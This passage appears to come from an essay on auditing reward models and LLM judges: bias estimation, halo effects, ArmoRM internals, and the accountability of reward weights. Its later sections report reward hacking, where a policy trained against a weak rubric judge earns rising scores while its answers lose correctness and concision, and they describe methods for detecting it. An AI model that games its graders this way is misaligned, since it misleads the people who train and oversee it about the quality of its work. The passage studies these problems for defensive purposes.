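One test measured whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its reward, which it shouldn't. FsfairX, the model ArmoRM was built on, gave −7.6 to a review that started with a vowel and was full of typos. GPT-4o's rewrite started with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing the rewrite with the original would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points. A second rewrite started with a vowel again, still without typos, and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero.

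Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives correct estimates on average if GPT-4o's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the reward independently of the attribute. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. On several leading reward models, length, complexity and helpfulness had much smaller effects than they appeared to have in a simple comparison of average rewards. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent bias towards long answers may come from flawed measurement. This is a reason to be cautious about ArmoRM's length correction, which removes a correlation with verbosity. If longer answers are sometimes better, the correction also removes some of the reward they should get.

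RATE measures effects on the total reward, but an auditor could apply the same procedure to each head. If making answers warmer without changing their facts raised the warmth score by 0.40 and the honesty score by 0.25, the honesty head would partly be measuring warmth. Some side effects are legitimate. For example, correcting a false claim should also make an answer more helpful. Before running the test, the auditor would have to decide which effects to expect.

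Correlations between heads take less computation but are harder to interpret, because halo is only one possible cause. Very high correlations are still a warning. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations above 0.93 for most criteria used by judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by a language model's verdicts. At that level, one criterion accounts for at least 86 percent of the variation in another.

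They also measured how much of a judge's overall verdict its scores on the stated criteria explain. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the scores left more than 90 percent of the variation in its verdicts unexplained, so an auditor would learn almost nothing about the verdicts from them. A developer can avoid this problem by calculating the overall score from the criterion scores, as ArmoRM does, instead of asking the judge for a separate verdict. Having the judge score one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main tests, may also reduce halo.

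Some researchers report reliability statistics such as Cronbach's alpha, which is high when scores on related items rise and fall together. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that these statistics depend partly on which answers the judge scored. They can't show how often a judge is right or in which direction it errs, because that requires comparing its scores with correct labels. Halo can raise alpha because it makes scores for different criteria move together.

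Auditors still need such checks when the criteria are plainly worded. In QA-LIGN, anyone can read the 167 questions that determine the reward, but the judge that answers them is the same uncensored 8-billion-parameter model that Dineen and colleagues set out to train. They chose it because safety-tuned models often refuse to judge harmful material. The validity of its score on a question about factual accuracy depends on which facts this small model has learned.

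### Looking inside ArmoRM

An auditor with access to a reward model's parameters can also study how it computes a score. The tools in Nadaf's *reward-lens* measure how much each part of the network moves the features in the direction that raises the reward.

In ArmoRM, that direction changes with the prompt. If $w_i$ is the list of coefficients for head $i$ and we leave out the length correction, the direction for prompt $x$ is

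$$\sum_i g_i(x)\, w_i$$

Suppose there are only two heads: a safety head that reads the first feature and a helpfulness head that reads the second. If the gate gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on one prompt, the direction is (0.9, 0.1). If it reverses the weights on a second prompt, the direction is (0.1, 0.9). An auditor who used the average of the heads, (0.5, 0.5), would expect the reward to rise by 0.25 when the first feature goes up by 1 and the second goes down by 0.5. On the second prompt, the reward would actually fall by 0.35. Nadaf warns that treating any single direction as ArmoRM's own would be misleading. The library also gives access to all 19 heads.

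Even with a fixed direction, a component's contribution to the score can differ from its causal importance. Nadaf calculated how much each of 64 components contributed to the score gap between a preferred and a rejected answer. He then replaced each component's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected one and measured how much the reward changed. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.03 for ArmoRM and −0.26 for an earlier Skywork model with a single score. It would be near 1 if the largest contributors also mattered most.

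On the Skywork model's helpfulness pair, the last layers contributed most, but replacing the output of the first layers had the largest effect. Nadaf attributes this difference to the rest of the network being able to compensate for changes in a late layer but not in an early one. He tested only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, so the exact correlations may not hold more widely.

The same caution applies to Nadaf's evidence that ArmoRM processes different qualities differently. He identified the ten components that contributed most on test pairs in each of four categories (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity), then measured the overlap between these sets, where 1 means identical. Overlap ranged from 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM and from 0.82 to 1 in the Skywork model. ArmoRM's lower overlap would be expected if it kept the qualities more separate. But the comparison relies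 on contributions, which did not predict causal effects, and the four qualities are categories of test pairs rather than ArmoRM's heads.

### Whether the model behaves as its scores suggest

The scores show what reward a model earned, but different models can earn the same reward for different reasons. In an example from a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, researchers teach a model that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in code, and the model starts writing more of them. The model may be trying to satisfy the grader, it may have inferred that users want list comprehensions too, or training may simply have made them more salient. The scores would look the same in all three cases, but the models might respond differently to a user who wanted an ordinary loop.

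A reward can also affect behavior where it was never applied. OpenAI used the Nerdy reward only when the prompt called for that personality, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion when the prompt did not. An auditor who read the list of rewards and the conditions for each would not have predicted this increase.

Policies can exploit separate criteria, just as they can exploit a single score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A judge model marked which criteria each answer met. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. The table gives the weighted share of these new credits that all three rejected.

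| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the scores kept rising after the answers had stopped improving. Many errors involved criteria with several parts. If a criterion requires an answer to recommend a doctor and list warning signs, the judge might give credit for the recommendation alone. Other errors came from giving credit when an answer only implied the required claim or made a different claim on the same topic. Both judges made these kinds of error in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

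The stronger judge did not solve the problem. After the policy's medical training with this judge, the three checking models compared its answers with those of the original policy. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they judged the answers as a whole. On 7-point scales, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

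Mahmoud and colleagues think the criteria were partly responsible. About 90 percent of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. A policy could therefore gain more by adding material than by checking it. They present this as a correlation, and they trained only one policy in each setting. Their checking models may also miss some of the same errors as the judges. Still, an auditor could have seen the imbalance in the weights before training, which is an advantage of written criteria over a single learned score.

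An auditor needs information beyond the training scores to detect exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* counters exploitation by leaving out a random subset of criteria at each training step, so that the policy never optimizes the same list twice. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair defective criteria before training.

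Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no other judge. They have the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are when the criteria are absent. A shrinking gap suggests that the policy is learning to meet the criteria unprompted. Within each training run, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the rewards from the three stronger models. Under the weaker judge, it indicated that training should stop, while the training reward did not.

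Separate scores can also make exploitation harder, as jointly trained scores did in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Separating one attribute was not enough in those experiments. A competing method with one reward for quality and another for length slightly improved the answers when used to choose among finished ones, but made them worse when used to train the policy. The larger model used to check the answers was also trained on preferences, so it may have missed the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

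### Who answers for the weights

When weights are written down, a critic can dispute a specific one. If a hospital's assistant gives completeness nine times as much weight as accuracy, someone can ask the developer to justify that choice. The same applies to a weight learned from data once a person has seen it. For example, a developer who noticed the negative weight on sycophancy in MORLAIF and kept it would be responsible for that decision.

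A gate makes this harder, because nobody chose weights such as the large one for code complexity in the request for synonyms. ArmoRM's developers are still responsible for the result, but they can't give a reason for that weight. They could report the average weights for different kinds of prompt and set limits on them in advance, and they could give reasons for those limits.

Scoring individual rules predates the current work on rubrics. In DeepMind's Sparrow (2022), people judged whether a chatbot's replies broke particular rules, and a model learned to predict those judgments. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) used a language model to grade answers against statements about desired and undesired behavior. Both give an auditor named rules to examine, but the auditor would also have to check the human labels in Sparrow and the grader and its instructions in Rule-Based Rewards.

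Many scores also make selective reporting easier. Suppose a new policy is no better than the old one on any of 19 scores, and each score has a 5 percent chance of appearing significantly better by luck. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one appears to improve is 1 − 0.95<sup>19</sup>, or about 62 percent. Correlation between the scores would lower this figure, but a developer could still publish the favorable results and omit the rest. Naming the scores before training and reporting all of them afterwards would prevent this.

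In its account of the goblins, OpenAI recently disclosed how one part of its reward affected a model. The account includes part of the Nerdy prompt and the share of datasets in which the reward favored creatures. It doesn't give that reward's weight or list the other rewards used with it, so outsiders can't check how much the Nerdy reward added to the total or whether other rewards encouraged the same habit.
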